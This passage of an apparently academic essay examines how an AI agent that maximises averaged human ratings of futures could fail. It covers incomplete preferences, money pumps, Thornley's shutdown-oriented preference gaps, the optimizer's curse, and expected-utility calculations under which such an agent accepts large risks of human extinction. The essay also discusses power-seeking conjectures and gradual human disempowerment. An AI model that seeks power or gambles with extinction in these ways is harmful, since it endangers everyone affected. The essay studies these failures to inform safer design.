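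The absence of cycles also doesn't show that the scores reflect what people value. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* considers people who don't read carefully and fall back on a default, such as a liking for familiar formats or short answers. If the default is a consistent ranking, the formula fits it perfectly. Suppose an answer's content gives it an advantage of 0.5 over its rival, but its unfamiliar format lowers its score by 0.8. Its fitted score is then 0.3 lower than its rival's, and the worse answer wins 57 percent of the time. Without further assumptions, we can't tell from the choices how much of this difference comes from content, attention or habit. This is a milder version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

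One way to keep the cycles is to predict the result of each comparison directly instead of giving each answer a single score. According to *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), models that score several qualities separately still can't represent cycles if they add up the scores before deciding, because the totals put the answers in a single order. Early models that took two answers at a time could represent cycles, but ranking 100 answers this way takes 4,950 comparisons instead of 100 scores. Newer methods are designed to represent cycles explicitly with less computation.

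The developer still has to choose an answer. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* describes Nash learning, in which Rémi Munos and colleagues treat the problem as a game between two players. Each player proposes an answer, and the one that people are more likely to prefer wins. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy. For the even circle, the equilibrium picks each answer a third of the time, so that no rival answer would beat the mixture more than half the time. For the uneven circle in the table, it picks A and C four ninths of the time each and B one ninth, although the fitted scores rank C last.

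Random choice is reasonable for a chatbot that answers millions of people, but much less attractive for Hibbard's agent, which might use it once to pick the future of a country. The method also measures only how often people prefer one future to another, not how much better it is. But a single score has a worse failing, because if A's fitted score rises slightly above the other two in the even circle, an agent that maximises the score will choose A every time, even though almost two thirds of people would still prefer C to A.

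### Ranking only where every function agrees

If the trouble is that someone can't compare two futures, a better repair is to drop completeness and keep the other conditions. Robert Aumann started work on this in 1962. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that such preferences correspond to a set of utility functions, $U$, instead of a single one:

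$$L \preceq M \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \sum_i p_i\,u(A_i) \leq \sum_i q_i\,u(A_i) \;\text{ for every } u \text{ in } U$$

As before, $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities of future $A_i$ in the lotteries $L$ and $M$. $M$ is at least as good as $L$ if every function in the set gives $M$ at least as high an expected utility as $L$. If some functions favour $L$ and others favour $M$, the two are incomparable.

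Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues mention someone who could stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty, or emigrate to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Suppose one utility function stresses security and the other stresses freedom:

| Future | Stressing security | Stressing freedom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: emigrate to the secure country | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
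| Improved A: the same, with slightly better pay | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| B: stay in the democracy | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| C: move somewhere poor and unfree | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Both functions rank C below everything else, so C is ruled out. Both rank the improved A above A. But they rank A and B in opposite orders, even after the improvement, so neither version of A is better or worse than B, as in the small-improvement argument. Averaging the two functions would make A and B equal, so a small pay rise would be enough to decide whether the person should give up political freedom.

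The set also ranks some gambles sensibly. Suppose an improved B has utilities of 0.41 and 0.81. One coin toss leads to A on heads and B on tails. Another leads to the improved B on heads and the improved A on tails. Whichever way the coin lands, the two results are incomparable. But both functions assign the second toss a higher expected utility (0.66 and 0.56, compared with 0.65 and 0.55 for the first). *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues for preferring the second toss because it offers the same chances of better results. Some philosophers would allow a person not to prefer it, since however the coin lands, they won't like its result more than the first toss's result.

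Designers could use a set of utility functions for people whose answers depend on how a question is asked. The agent could treat a model human's answers to each version of a question as a separate utility function, instead of averaging them, and act only on rankings that all the functions support. It would then have no preference between two gambles if the person would rather play one but put a higher price on the other. Like averaging, this method doesn't correct errors that all the versions share. It also can't represent circular preferences or Allais's choices, because a set of utility functions always produces preferences that satisfy transitivity and independence.

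The main drawback is that the agent can rank fewer pairs of options as the set of functions grows. If it represented each person on the designers' list with a separate function in the set, two people with exactly opposite tastes would be enough to leave no option better than any other. The method therefore suits conflicts within one person better than conflicts between people, which equation 12 would still have to handle in some other way.

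A simpler representation gives every option two numbers, an upper and a lower utility. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, show how to estimate the distribution of such numbers from records of what groups of people chose. With suitable additional data, their method can reject the hypothesis that everyone's preferences are complete. They apply it to the 2018 mid-term elections in Ohio. Two numbers are easier to learn than a set of functions, but they lose information. For example, if one option beats another only when its lower utility exceeds the other's upper utility, the improved A no longer beats A, because its range of 0.31 to 0.91 overlaps A's range of 0.30 to 0.90.

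### Eckersley's uncertain objectives

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about people should not have utility functions at all. He starts from a problem in population ethics, where philosophers have proved that several appealing principles can't all be true. The simplest proof he discusses, by Gustaf Arrhenius, goes roughly as follows:

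1. Take a population of very happy people. Making them slightly happier and adding many people whose lives are barely worth living doesn't make things worse.
2. Spreading welfare equally over this larger population, at a level just above that of its worst-off members, is at least as good, because it removes the inequality.
3. Raising everyone in the equal population slightly is better still.
4. But the original population of very happy people is at least as good as any number of people with lives barely worth living, which takes us back to the start.

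A utility function has to violate one of these four principles. Learning the function from people doesn't avoid this, since people who accept all four will give cyclic rankings. Hibbard's fixed list of people removes some of these questions from the calculation, because the number of raters never changes. But the model humans may still accept all four principles when they rate futures with different populations.

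Eckersley first proposes letting the system treat some outcomes as incomparable. He proves that at least two comparisons in the circle must then be uncertain, because if only one were, the agent could infer it from the others.

In his second proposal, the system has a probability for each comparison, such as a 70 percent chance that one outcome is better. The probabilities around a circle can't all be close to certainty, because any complete ranking breaks at least one link. The chances of breaking each link must therefore add up to at least 1. In a circle with $n$ links, at least one principle has at least a $1/n$ chance of being broken, which is 25 percent for the four steps above. The man with three moods reaches this limit, because each mood breaks one of the three links.

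A system with this kind of uncertainty still needs a way to choose what to do. Eckersley lists several options for when two outcomes are incomparable, including doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random and looking for a clearly better action. He accepts that none is ideal. Doing nothing, for instance, is also a choice with consequences. If the system has a probability that each action is best, it could take the most probable one when it leads by a set margin, and otherwise ask for supervision.

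Whether the agent hesitates depends more on its decision rule than on its uncertainty. If it had a utility function for each possible ranking and averaged them by probability, it would again have a single utility function and would hesitate as little as before. Hibbard's agent averages over a person's uncertain answers this way in equation 9. Eckersley's margin instead lets disagreement among the rankings stop the agent.

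He also conjectures that powerful agents whose objectives are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain objectives won't, unless those others threaten a wide range of objectives. He proves neither claim. The second looks doubtful, since an agent that is uncertain about its objective may still find that more power would help under every objective it considers.

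### Trades that leave an agent worse off

The main objection to incomplete preferences is that an agent with them can lose out through a series of trades. Suppose it has the improved A from the table and someone offers B in exchange. It doesn't consider B worse, so it may accept. If someone then offers the original A for B, it may accept that too. It would then have the original A, which both of its utility functions rank below the improved A it started with.

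Philosophers call a series of trades that an agent would accept despite losing money overall a money pump, because a trader could repeat it and collect a small profit each time. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson claims to give compelling arguments of this kind for completeness, transitivity and independence, and something close to one for continuity. If he is right, a rational agent must have a utility function, and an agent designed without one has a defect.

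The money pump works best on circular preferences. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for every trade around the circle, because each trade gives it something it likes better. After three trades at €1 each, it is back where it began and €3 poorer. If an agent's preferences are incomplete and it doesn't rank A against B, its preferences don't require it to trade either one for the other.

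The philosopher Elliott Thornley bases his reply on this difference. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, an agent is safe from the pump as long as it never accepts anything worse than an option it has already turned down. An agent that gave up the improved A for B would then refuse to trade B for A. Following this rule never requires it to act against its preferences, because it doesn't prefer A to B. Thornley also points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which people often cite in this debate, doesn't mention exploitation.

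Gustafsson's argument relies on further principles of rationality, one of which is that the right choice at any point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there, not on what it gave up earlier. If two agents both have B and are offered A, they face the same choice with the same possible results, even if one of them once turned down the improved A. It seems odd that this agent must refuse A while the other may accept it. People who let past losses influence a decision in this way usually seem to be making a mistake.

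Another principle is, roughly, that an agent should avoid a situation that might leave it worse off and can't leave it better off. The obvious reply is that an agent that controls its later choices can enter the situation and not make the choice that would leave it worse off.

The principle about past choices is harder to assess. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think Thornley's and Petersen's arguments give strong reasons to doubt it. An agent can easily avoid a sure loss by remembering its past choices, and Hibbard's agent already keeps a complete record of its actions. But the principle has some appeal of its own, and rejecting it merely because it leads to completeness would beg the question.

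Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proves a formal version of the reply. It responds to John Wentworth and David Lorell, who had argued that gaps in an agent's preferences make it follow plans worse than others available to it. Petersen proposes a rule for choosing over time and proves that an agent with incomplete preferences avoids such plans if it follows the rule. Thornley's own argument assumes that the agent knows in advance which trades it will face and can predict its later choices. Without that knowledge, the rule can fail. Suppose the agent turns down the improved A for B, then B unexpectedly becomes impossible and only A and C remain. Both are worse than the improved A, so the rule forbids both. One can fairly blame this on the agent's lack of foresight rather than its preferences, but real agents always lack some foresight.

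Another reply is that the rule makes the agent's preferences complete in practice. After choosing B over the improved A, the agent will refuse to trade B for the original A, just as if it preferred B. From outside, it may look like an agent with an ordinary utility function, and such an agent would presumably be simpler to build.

This seems true of a single history, but it leaves out what the agent might have done instead. It would have been equally consistent if it had kept the improved A. An agent that maximises the average of the two functions would keep the improved A every time, so it would push everyone in this position toward the secure country. The agent with incomplete preferences has no reason to do this. It can leave the first choice to the person and treat it as settled only afterwards, which is close to what Chang thinks people do when they commit to a career.

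The money-pump argument therefore doesn't show that designers have to give an agent complete preferences. If it fails, the other conditions are affected too, because, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, Gustafsson uses completeness to derive transitivity, independence and continuity. The dispute also matters in practice, because Thornley wants to use preference gaps to build an agent that willingly shuts down when someone presses a button. Such an agent would not be much use if the gaps made it easy to exploit.

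### Giving up preferences as the basis

Even a set of utility functions shows only which options a person ranks above others, not why. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose modelling human decisions in three stages. In their model, people first evaluate the options by separate concepts, such as helpfulness, beauty or health. They then weigh these evaluations against one another as far as they can in the context, which may leave some options incomparable. Finally, they decide. Such a model would include the reasons for a judgment, which a rating leaves out, and this could help it predict judgments about new situations. De Font-Reaulx also hopes to predict such judgments, by learning how values are connected.

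But this is a model of people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want an AI system to follow standards that fit its social role instead of simply satisfying whatever preferences it finds. A general-purpose assistant would do what a good assistant does, and a system with a narrow task would follow criteria for that task. Everyone with a stake in a system would negotiate and agree on its standards. There would be many systems with different standards instead of a single agent acting on humanity's combined preferences.

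This proposal still allows utility functions for narrow tasks. Within such a task, people are usually willing to weigh their values against one another, so a single score can represent what they want well enough. Problems arise when one system works across many contexts and adds up its scores. If an assistant earns 10 points for finding a recipe and 4 for filling in a tax return, it can raise its total by persuading people to ask for recipes.

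To prevent this, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues adapt Thornley's idea. The assistant would rank the ways of carrying out a request but treat futures with different sequences of requests as incomparable, so it would have no reason to prefer requests for recipes. The researchers admit that nobody knows how to build this into a large system, and that it may be unnecessary if all powerful systems keep to narrow tasks.

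The proposal avoids much of the difficulty of equation 12. Nobody has to rate complete futures or put everyone's feelings on a common scale. A system can follow a rule against deceiving its users without knowing how bad a deception would be on a scale from 0 to 1. People can also agree more easily on how an assistant should behave than on how the world should go, because people with very different values can want the same things from an assistant.

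Replacing preferences with negotiated standards loses the guidance that Hibbard was trying to provide, because his agent could compare any two futures, while a standard for assistants may not cover a situation that its negotiators never imagined. Standards also need interpretation, which was the problem when Hibbard's company head told his system not to harm anyone. And people negotiate based on what they want, so the standards still depend on their preferences, which in turn depend on how a question is worded. Negotiators can at least argue with each other and revise a standard once they see its effects, which a model human giving a number can't do.

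Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe their paper as a research agenda, not a decisive case for any one claim. Its strongest part is the argument that designers have alternatives to a single utility function. It is weaker on what to do if somebody builds a very powerful agent with a wide range of action. Such an agent would constantly face choices that no agreed role covers, and it would need a way to rank the outcomes.

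## Whether a low value for extinction keeps the agent from causing it

Hibbard argued that, despite the two flaws he had admitted, his agent would not cause human extinction. He never claimed that it would rank every pair of futures correctly.

He was answering a worry that Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom had raised about machines with almost any goal. In Bostrom's example, a machine whose only goal is to compute pi may destroy humanity to remove threats to itself and to get more computing power. Hibbard calls such steps unintended instrumental actions. Hibbard argues roughly as follows that his agent would not take any that lead to extinction:

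1. Every sane person rates human extinction close to the minimum of 0.
2. The agent's utility for a future is an average of people's ratings, so its utility for extinction is also close to 0.
3. The agent acts only in ways that raise its utility.
4. Therefore, nothing the agent does as a means to another end will cause extinction.

Giving extinction a low value requires people to agree only about the worst case. Someone may prefer flat A to B, B to C, and C to A, or rate a future 0.6 or 0.8 depending on how the question is asked, and still rate extinction far below all of these. The experiments on circular choices and Allais's gambles give no reason to expect otherwise. The difference between how people value an outcome when they visualise it and when they experience it also matters little here, since nobody could experience an extinct world.

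The argument covers only what the agent does knowingly, so it doesn't rule out extinction caused by a wrong prediction. In his book, Hibbard assumes that the agent predicts the results of its actions accurately, because the AI systems that concern him would predict better than people do.

### How people judge extinction

Most people think that extinction would be bad, but the majority is smaller than Hibbard's first premise suggests. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 183 Americans whether it would be bad or not, and 78 percent said that it would. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 meant "definitely bad", the average was 5.61. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, offered three answers:

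| Survey | People | Bad | Neither | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 | 185 | 68.6% | 24.9% | 6.5% |
| China, 2023 | 143 | 69.9% | 21.0% | 9.1% |
| United States, 2024 | 251 | 66.1% | 27.1% | 6.8% |

These surveys recruited people online and described extinction in a few words instead of showing it. The answers also depended on the format of the question. In the 2024 survey, 66 percent of respondents called extinction bad, but when the same people then rated it on a scale from "not bad at all" to "extremely bad", 74 percent chose a point above the middle.

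Still, we can't dismiss about a third of the respondents as insane, because some ethical theories hold that extinction is bad only because of the suffering it causes, and a person might reasonably be neutral about a painless one. Most people in the 2024 survey imagined a catastrophe with a great deal of suffering. A model human who looks at an empty world afterwards would see none of that suffering, and might see thriving forests. But respondents also gave weight to the loss of all human progress and to a duty to protect future generations, so many would probably rate the empty world low anyway.

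If everyone in the 2022 American survey who called extinction bad rated it at 0, those who were neutral rated it at 0.5 and the rest rated it at 1, the average would be about 0.19. That is probably well below the average rating of the present, though not close to the minimum. A weaker version of the first premise therefore seems right, and it still gives the agent a reason to avoid extinction.

The agent would still need people's opinions even if it applied Hibbard's rule that the dead count as 0 to everyone in the future on display. Extinction would automatically score 0, but so would a thriving world 150 years from now, because everybody on today's list will be dead by then.

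People also don't always see extinction as much worse than other disasters. Schubert and colleagues adapted a question from Derek Parfit, asking people to rank no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. Those who ranked the three in that order then said which was the greater loss, the step from no deaths to 80 percent or the step from 80 to 100 percent. Only 23 percent of 213 people in a British sample chose the second step, as did 19 percent of 144 Americans and 37 percent of 65 Oxford students. When participants read that survivors could go on to a long future, the figure rose to 50 percent in Britain and 39 percent in the United States. When they read that survivors would have a future without war, crime or sadness, between 67 and 77 percent in each sample chose the second step.

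Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and neglect the long-term consequences. Hibbard's design partly corrects for this, because the agent adds up ratings over time. Suppose model humans rate a world without a catastrophe at 0.5, a world that has just lost 80 percent of its people at 0.1, and an extinct world at 0.01. If the survivors' world recovers to 0.5 after 50 years, then with one rating a year and a discount of 0.99, its weighted average is 0.34. Losing the first 80 percent therefore lowers the average by 0.16, and losing the last 20 percent lowers it by another 0.33. The agent treats the second loss as greater, although the ratings just after the disaster drop by 0.4 for the first loss and only 0.09 for the second.

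### Why a low value still allows a gamble

The argument goes wrong at the third premise. The agent raises its *expected* utility, so a terrible outcome counts only in proportion to its probability. Suppose everybody rates extinction at 0.01, the present state of the world at 0.5 and a very good future at 0.9. The agent can leave things as they are, or it can carry out a plan that leads to extinction with probability $p$ and to the good future otherwise. It will prefer the plan if

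$$0.01p + 0.9(1-p) > 0.5$$

This holds whenever $p$ is below 0.4/0.89, or about 45 percent. Hibbard doesn't discuss such a case. The ratings are invented, but they satisfy his first two premises.

The function $f$, which gives extra weight to low ratings, makes the agent somewhat more cautious. With $f(x) = \log_2(1+x)$, which meets Hibbard's conditions, the three ratings become 0.014, 0.585 and 0.926, and the limit falls to about 37 percent.

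Rating extinction even lower hardly helps. If everyone put it at exactly 0, the limit under the plain average would still be 44 percent. How people rate the present matters much more:

| Rating of the present | Highest acceptable risk, plain average | Highest acceptable risk, with $f$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 67% | 60% |
| 0.50 | 45% | 37% |
| 0.70 | 22% | 18% |
| 0.85 | 6% | 4% |

The agent would therefore gamble most readily when people are dissatisfied with the world, whether or not they would want to gamble themselves.

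Economists have found similar results for society as a whole. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) models an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent chance of extinction each year, with the utility of death set at 0. A planner who maximises expected utility decides how long to run the AI. If utility rises with the logarithm of consumption, the planner runs it for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one-in-three chance of ending humanity. If the utility function flattens faster and has an upper limit, the planner stops after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 percent. Jones made up the annual risk for illustration, and at 2 percent a year even the planner with logarithmic utility would never start the AI.

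Hibbard's ratings also have an upper limit, but his agent could still be less cautious than the second planner. That planner is cautious mainly because people already have most of the utility they could ever get. Jones chose the function to fit estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption. Present life therefore has six sevenths (about 0.86) of the highest possible utility, and even unlimited wealth would justify a risk of at most one in seven. Hibbard's model humans could easily rate the present much lower than 0.86.

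Jones also finds that cautious planners may accept large risks of extinction if AI would lower death rates enough, because extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra consumption does. Hibbard's agent might similarly risk extinction for a future without ageing if people rate that future very highly.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate what chance of immediate extinction a planner would accept to raise economic growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year. With a discount rate of 3 percent, the planner would accept a 45 percent chance under logarithmic utility, but only 0.28 percent under a function that flattens somewhat faster. They prefer the second kind of function, which fits most estimates of people's attitudes to risk, though they warn that applying such estimates to extinction is "uncharted territory". Both functions give extinction the lowest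 possible utility, yet the acceptable risks differ by a factor of about 160, so ranking extinction last does little to determine how much risk of it an agent should accept.

### Extinction after a long delay

The agent may even choose certain extinction if it is far enough away. Suppose the agent can raise the value of everyone's life from 0.5 to 0.9, but only with a treatment that makes everyone infertile. The display would show healthy, contented adults for several decades, then an empty world. With one rating a year and a discount of 0.99, the agent would choose the treatment over a permanent 0.5 if extinction were more than about 80 years away. With a discount of 0.999, the delay would have to be about 800 years.

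Model humans might notice the missing children and lower their ratings, which would help. But the calculation doesn't depend on this particular disaster. Hibbard's discount has to be below 1, so a long enough run of good years always outweighs the extinction that follows, unless the agent can find a plan that offers both good lives and survival.

In Growiec and Prettner's model, with the same growth and discount rates as before, a planner with logarithmic utility accepts guaranteed extinction if it is at least 42 years away. With the more cautious utility function, the planner accepts it if it is at least 196 years away.

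### Futures worse than extinction

If extinction sits at the bottom of the scale, a worse future can't score much lower. Suppose people rate a good future at 0.9, extinction at 0.01 and a world of permanent agony at 0. One plan offers a 50 percent chance of the good future and otherwise leads to extinction. Another offers a 51 percent chance and otherwise leads to permanent agony. The first scores 0.455 and the second 0.459, so the agent chooses the second. Most people would surely accept a slightly smaller chance of the good future to avoid a large risk of permanent agony.

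Growiec and Prettner also assume that life never has lower utility than death, which they set at 0. They mention that people might survive in a dystopia under AI rule, with physical or mental suffering, but their model can't treat such a life as worse than death.

People could instead reserve 0 for the worst future they can imagine and rate extinction higher. This would contradict Hibbard's first premise, but it wouldn't by itself make the agent more reckless. If people shifted all their other ratings in proportion, the plain average would rank gambles among those futures as before.

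Ordinary futures would then get very similar ratings. If permanent agony is nine times as far below extinction as the best future is above it, extinction moves to 0.90, the present to 0.95 and the good future to 0.99. Rewording a question could easily shift a rating by more than the 0.04 between the present and the good future.

If only some people used the scale this way, anyone who still put extinction at 0 and the good future at 0.9 would have ten times as much influence on the choice between those outcomes as someone who had switched, even though both people may care about the choice equally.

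### Catastrophes that look good

Hibbard extends his conclusion to any instrumental action that a large majority of people would abhor. This broader claim is harder to defend, because most other disasters are harder to recognise than extinction. A display might mislead people even about extinction if machines that looked and talked like humans had replaced everyone.

Growiec and Prettner describe how people could lose control of their affairs without any obvious disaster. Firms and individuals hand decisions to AI because it is cheaper and faster, and competition forces reluctant ones to do the same. Eventually humans cannot take the decisions back. Consumption may grow very quickly during this process, so displays of such a world could show people who are richer and healthier than anyone today. If model humans rate such a world at 0.9 because they don't notice that its inhabitants have lost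 control, Hibbard's argument gives the agent no reason to avoid it.

### Changing how the agent treats extinction

A defender of Hibbard could have the agent compare plans first by their chance of extinction and use people's ratings only to break ties. Coleman and colleagues mention a rule of this kind, the lexical precautionary principle, as an alternative to expected value. It would stop the agent from accepting a higher risk of extinction in exchange for better lives. But almost any two plans differ slightly in their chance of extinction, so people's ratings would hardly ever matter, and the agent would make everyone miserable if doing so reduced the risk by one in a billion.

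A large negative utility for extinction is less extreme, but designers would have to set it at about −400,000 to lower the acceptable risk in the earlier example from 45 percent to one in a million. The agent would then let everybody's rating fall from 0.5 to 0.1 to remove a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. The number would also come from the designers, whereas Hibbard wanted the agent's values to come from people.

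Designers could instead forbid any plan whose chance of extinction exceeds a fixed limit and have the agent use the ratings to choose among the rest. The agent would have no reason to make people miserable for tiny reductions in a risk already below the limit. But the limit would have to cover everything the agent does over its lifetime. If it applied to each action separately and the agent took a thousand one-in-a-million risks a day, the chance of extinction would reach 50 percent in less than two years.

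The rule would also have to allow for risks that the agent didn't create. In the 2022 American survey, the median estimate of the chance of extinction within 100 years was 5 percent. If the true figure is close to that, a limit of one in a million would rule out every plan, including doing nothing. Designers could apply the limit only to the risk that the agent adds, but they would then need to estimate what would have happened without the agent.

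A fixed limit also violates continuity, because no benefit can justify a plan that is just over it. The agent might change its plans when a small piece of news moves a probability across the limit, as the clinic's system did in the earlier example. The rule also depends on accurate estimates of very small probabilities. Hibbard's agent gets these from a single world model, and if that model leaves out some kind of disaster, the agent will treat plans that risk that disaster as safe. Even so, a limit on added risk seems the most workable of these changes, because it restrains the agent without letting the risk of extinction determine every choice.

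People could instead rate lotteries rather than separate futures. A model human would explore both the good future and the extinct world, learn that a plan has a 45 percent chance of leading to extinction, and then rate the whole plan. Many people would probably rate it very low, even if they rate the present at only 0.5. These ratings would reflect their attitudes to risk, which ratings of separate futures leave out.

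People don't seem to have settled opinions about how much risk of extinction is too much. Coleman and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be this century for its prevention to be society's highest priority. The median answer was 20 percent, but it was 9.5 percent among those who had first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of one million. The survey asked about priority rather than acceptable risk, but the result suggests that ratings of lotteries could depend heavily on what people consider first.

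Teaching people about probability may not fix this. In another experiment, with 568 Americans, some participants took a 10- to 15-minute lesson on how to multiply an event's probability by the size of its consequences. Their median answer was 20 percent, compared with 22 percent for those who had no lesson, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Using ratings of lotteries would also allow the agent's choices to violate independence, as in the Allais paradox. The agent might then abandon a plan halfway through even though everything had gone as expected. Most of the risks it has to weigh would also be very small, and although a display can show an extinct world in detail, it can't show the difference between a one-in-a-million and a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction.

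## What maximising does to the errors in the estimate

The calculations about extinction treated people's ratings as correct. Hibbard's agent has only estimates of those ratings, and it searches an enormous number of futures for the one with the highest estimate. That search favours futures whose ratings it overestimates, so errors that would hardly matter in a single rating can determine what the agent does.

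### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of each option and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest is usually too high, because an option is more likely to rank first if its value has been overestimated. Something similar happens when builders bid for contracts, since the firm with the lowest bid has often underestimated its costs.

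Suppose that every future is truly worth 0.5, and that the ratings have independent errors that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 0.1. About two thirds of the ratings then fall between 0.4 and 0.6. The highest of $n$ ratings averages

$$0.5 + 0.1\int x\; n\,F(x)^{n-1} f(x)\,dx$$

where $f$ is the standard bell curve and $F(x)$ is the chance that a single draw from it falls below $x$. The more futures the agent compares, the higher the winner's rating, though its true value stays at 0.5. The last column below shows how often the winner would also beat a familiar future that is worth 0.7 and that the agent rates correctly.

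| Futures compared | Average rating of the winner | Chance that the winner beats the familiar future |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.65 | 21% |
| 100 | 0.75 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | Over 99.9% |

The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) points out that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate, not necessarily a bad decision. If the agent chooses only among the equal futures, it loses nothing whichever one it picks. But if it also considers the familiar future, a wide search makes it almost certain to choose a future worth 0.5 over the familiar one, which is worth 0.7.

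The curse doesn't require equal options or normal errors, as long as each estimate is right on average. Let $\hat v_c$ and $v_c$ be the estimate and true value of the chosen option, and $\hat v_b$ and $v_b$ those of the option that is truly best. The proof, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out, takes one line:

$$\hat v_c - v_c \;\geq\; \hat v_c - v_b \;\geq\; \hat v_b - v_b$$

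The first inequality holds because the best option is worth at least as much as the chosen one, and the second because the chosen one has the highest estimate. The right-hand side is zero on average, so the average error of the chosen option can't be below zero.

The curse shrinks as the real differences between the options grow, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler reported before they corrected an error in their three-option simulation in 2007. On Hibbard's scale, with the same errors as before, an agent choosing among futures worth 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 would overrate its choice by 0.054 on average, compared with the 0.022 implied by the original figures. It would pick the best future 73 percent of the time. If the gaps between the futures were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the average overestimate would fall to 0.021 and the agent would pick the best future 92 percent of the time.

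Hibbard's agent also maximises at every later step of its plans. The blog post describes decision trees that nest choices and averages in the same way, and using the highest estimate from each choice in the averages makes the whole tree look better than it is. Suppose one action leads to a future that is worth 0.6 and correctly rated, while another leaves ten choices open, all worth 0.5. If errors in the estimates make the best of those ten look worth about 0.65, the agent takes the second action and gets 0.5.

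### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate with some scepticism, by moving it towards what one would have expected before making it. Statisticians call this Bayesian shrinkage. If $m$ is the expected value beforehand and $r$ the rating, the corrected estimate is

$$\alpha r + (1-\alpha)m, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1 + (\sigma_{\text{error}}/\sigma_{\text{true}})^2}$$

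Here $\sigma_{\text{error}}$ is the standard deviation of the errors and $\sigma_{\text{true}}$ is that of the true values. In the first example, the futures all have the same true value, so $\sigma_{\text{true}}$ is zero. This makes $\alpha$ zero and every corrected estimate 0.5, which is the true value.

The correction matters most when the agent understands some futures better than others. Suppose true values average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 for familiar futures and 0.2 for strange ones. The weight $\alpha$ is then 0.8 for familiar futures and 0.2 for strange ones. A familiar future rated 0.65 gets a corrected value of 0.62, while a strange one rated 0.85 gets 0.57, so the correction changes the agent's choice from the strange future to the familiar one.

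*The best cause will disappoint you*, a blog post by titotal, simulates this situation with imaginary charities. The true number of lives saved per million dollars had a standard deviation of 100 across charities. The estimates had errors of 50 for fifteen well-understood charities and 200 for fifteen speculative ones. Over ten thousand runs, picking the highest estimate meant picking a speculative charity 93 percent of the time, usually wrongly. Ignoring the speculative charities saved nearly twice as many lives. With the correction, the simulation picked a well-understood charity 90 percent of the time and made the right choice between the two groups in 75 percent of runs.

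When its assumptions are right, shrinkage removes the curse completely. The corrected estimate is the average true value of all futures with the same rating and uncertainty, so it is right on average even for the future the agent picks. Shrinkage doesn't reorder options that are equally uncertain and had the same expected value before they were rated, so it can't help the agent find a better future among them. The agent can use it only to judge how much value to expect and whether a well-understood alternative is better.

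The two standard deviations are hard to know because an agent sees only ratings, whose spread combines real differences with errors. The simulations in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) show that ordinary shrinkage stays optimal even with very noisy data if its assumptions match reality, but gets worse as true values depart from those assumptions. Hibbard's agent could therefore dismiss a future that really is much better than the present. The best correction also depends on the decision-maker's goal, according to *Valuing Winners* (2026), which treats estimating a winner's value and limiting regret as separate objectives. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* argues that Bayesian corrections are often unrealistic where people understand the uncertainty poorly, which would certainly include life in a world unlike any that has existed.

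A wide search also magnifies the effect of mistakes in the correction. Suppose the agent assumes errors of 0.05 and true differences of 0.1, when the errors are really 0.1 and the futures don't differ in value. The highest-rated of 1,000 futures is rated 0.82, which the agent corrects to 0.76, so it still gives up the familiar future worth 0.7.

### Errors that people share

Hibbard's agent averages the ratings of everyone on the designers' list, which protects well against random errors. If each person's rating has an independent error of 0.1, the average over a million people has an error of only 0.0001. The highest-rated of 1,000 equally good futures would then be overrated by about 0.0003.

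Averaging doesn't reduce errors that people share. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the shared error and $e$ that of each person's own error, the average over $N$ people has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{s^2 + e^2/N}$$

With a shared error of 0.05, averaging a million raters is hardly more accurate than averaging a hundred. The highest-rated of 1,000 futures, each worth 0.5, would get an average rating of 0.66.

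Some shared errors are harmless. If everyone overrates every future by 0.1, the ranking stays the same. Smith and Winkler give the example of two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 percent of the time, and the analyst picks an option with an estimate that is too high. If the errors always agree, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the estimate for the chosen option is right on average. The errors that mislead Hibbard's agent are the ones people share about one future but not about its rivals.

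His design is likely to produce many such errors. All the model humans belong to a single world model, so a mistake in it about people in general affects all their ratings. The digital twins' shared liking for hiring by algorithm was a mistake of this kind. Real people also share errors, such as exaggerating how long they would be unhappy after a loss. And if the display of a future hides something important, it probably hides it from every visitor.

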